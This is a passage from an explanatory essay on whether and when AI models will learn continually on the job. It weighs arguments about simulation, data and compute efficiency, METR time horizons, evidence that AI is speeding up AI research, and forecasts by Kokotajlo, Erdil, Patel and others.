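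Reed has two objections to simulating the missing practice. He argues first that automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was teaching the right thing. Even in programming, he writes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. His second objection is that some information doesn't exist until people respond to a real product or decision. For example, he spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, but his plans usually fail within minutes because the other players do things he hadn't expected.

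Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a related view. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating what it knows. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

Reed extends his argument to learning itself. He doubts that researchers shut away in a data centre could find an excellent learning algorithm, because they would have no realistic range of problems to test it on. This part is less convincing, because the researchers could test an algorithm on skills that people already know how to measure, as in the linear algebra experiment that Byrnes proposed. An algorithm that did well on many such tests would probably be useful elsewhere too.

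AI companies also have plenty of contact with the outside world. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and he complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. If companies learned to use that experience, they could get some of the practice Reed thinks they need. But they would still have to wait for results that take months or years.

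Reed therefore expects AI to improve in one field after another as companies deploy it and collect data. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) similarly argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### If models suddenly learned as efficiently as people

Greenblatt has a simple argument for why efficient learning would matter so much. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in mid-2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives:

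10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If an AI learned as efficiently as the best people and used about as much computation as a brain, the computation in one training run would be enough for 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that the computing power for vastly superhuman AI already exists. He infers that the first AI to automate research will probably either learn less efficiently than people or need much more computation for each example.

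The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation, which is very uncertain. If the brain does 1,000 times more computation than Greenblatt assumes, the same training run would equal only about three lifetimes of brain computation. Text would not be a constraint, because at Patel's figure of 200 million words per childhood, 3,300 people would need about 660 billion words, far less than frontier models already train on. Practice would be harder to supply, since training 3,300 surgeons requires a great many patients.

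A single system would also have to combine the learning from separate lifetimes. Patel mentions Millidge's suggestion that agents could do different jobs and training could then combine what they had learned in a shared model. Patel expects each additional agent to add less as their number grows. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

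A breakthrough in data efficiency might need more computation. The post that started the discussion with Byrnes argues that most known ways to learn from less data do. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write new documents based on related ones, then added the new documents to its training data. Models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have given, but writing the documents took additional computation. EfficientZero and self-distillation also save data by using more computation.

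Byrnes expects a method that needs much less computing power, and has guessed that a developer could use it to train human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. The post's author thinks it would take at least 1,000 times as much computing power. If Byrnes is right, governments could not control advanced AI by restricting access to large data centres.

If models suddenly learned as efficiently as people without much computing power, many more local tasks would be worth teaching them (see the last row of the table). A company could explain a task to an assistant as it would to a new employee, without building a training program. Copies that shared what they learned could then improve faster than any person. Nesov thinks developers could scale up a working prototype within a year, as they did with RLVR in 2025, so the change could spread quickly.

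In December 2025 Patel doubted that continual learning would arrive suddenly. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but developers have been improving it ever since. Patel expected continual learning to develop in the same way, starting with a weak version that competitors would soon copy.

### What time horizons measure

Many forecasts rely on METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

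These trends apply to tasks that Redwood Research describes as easily verified and self-contained. In a self-contained task, the instructions and files supply most of what the worker needs to know. One reader of METR's research gave the example of writing a program to decode an unfamiliar file format, which takes a person about an hour and which a model could do with all the example files in its context. Fixing a bug in a large project might also take an engineer an hour, but only after months of working on that project, so it depends much more on earlier learning.

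A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn on the job, as Byrnes argued about eight-hour programming tasks. But the longer a task is, the more a person has to learn while doing it. Patel says employers often claim that new employees take six months to become useful, which is about 1,000 working hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double six times to reach that length. This would take about two years if horizons doubled every four months, the rate Anthropic reported in June 2026.

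That calculation doesn't mean models will learn like employees by 2028, because a model could complete a six-month software project with clear requirements using mainly skills from training. A useful test of such learning would include long tasks that depend on something the model can learn only by doing the work, such as how a particular client makes decisions. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether models would keep improving at the same rate on such work.

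### Evidence from AI research itself

Kokotajlo's and Patel's forecasts assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and there is some evidence that this has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Patel, METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI.

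If research on learning would otherwise succeed in mid-2032, doubling its speed from November 2026 would bring success forward to about September 2029. For success by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo forecast, the research would have to go about 2.6 times as fast. However, METR's finding covers well-scoped tasks, and a new way for models to learn may not come from tasks that anyone can define so clearly in advance.

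Patel reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", according to the company's own index, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Patel also cites OpenAI figures showing that, over the summer, the 10% of its researchers who used AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth to over $7,000. This shows that they find the agents useful, but not that their progress increased by the same factor.

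OpenAI has a more specific goal, which it calls an automated research intern. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reported that OpenAI envisaged hundreds of thousands of these interns within about nine months, and a fully automated research workforce in about two years. In September, OpenAI said it had reached the intern stage by its own measurements. By this it meant doing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

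Outside researchers tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and newer models may do better, but the outcome is consistent with Lambert's view that AI is speeding up engineering more than it is supplying new ideas.

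### Predictions for 2026 and 2027

Some researchers expected developers to solve continual learning by now. In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Douglas went further and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel made a weaker prediction in December 2025, that in 2026 laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress but far from human level.

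Accounts from later in 2026 suggest that Douglas was too optimistic. Around the end of August, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as still consisting of text files that a program puts into the model's context. It also criticized Claude's memory for often bringing up irrelevant details, such as connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Patel made his remark about his video editor on 24 November. A video editor had been the main example in his June 2025 forecast, so he evidently thought that models still couldn't learn on the job in the sense he had meant.

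Whether this counts as a failed prediction depends partly on what "solved" means. Amodei had said that longer contexts might be enough, and in 2026 models became much better at working out unfamiliar games within a session. That might satisfy someone who cared mainly about short, self-contained tasks, but it falls well short of an assistant that gets better at one person's job over six months.

Forecasts for the next few years still differ. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation, published on 27 November, between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to be able to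 beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, by the end of 2027. Some of those games take people hundreds of hours to master, so success would be good evidence of deep skill. To judge how efficiently the AI had learned, observers would also need to know how much it had practised each game.
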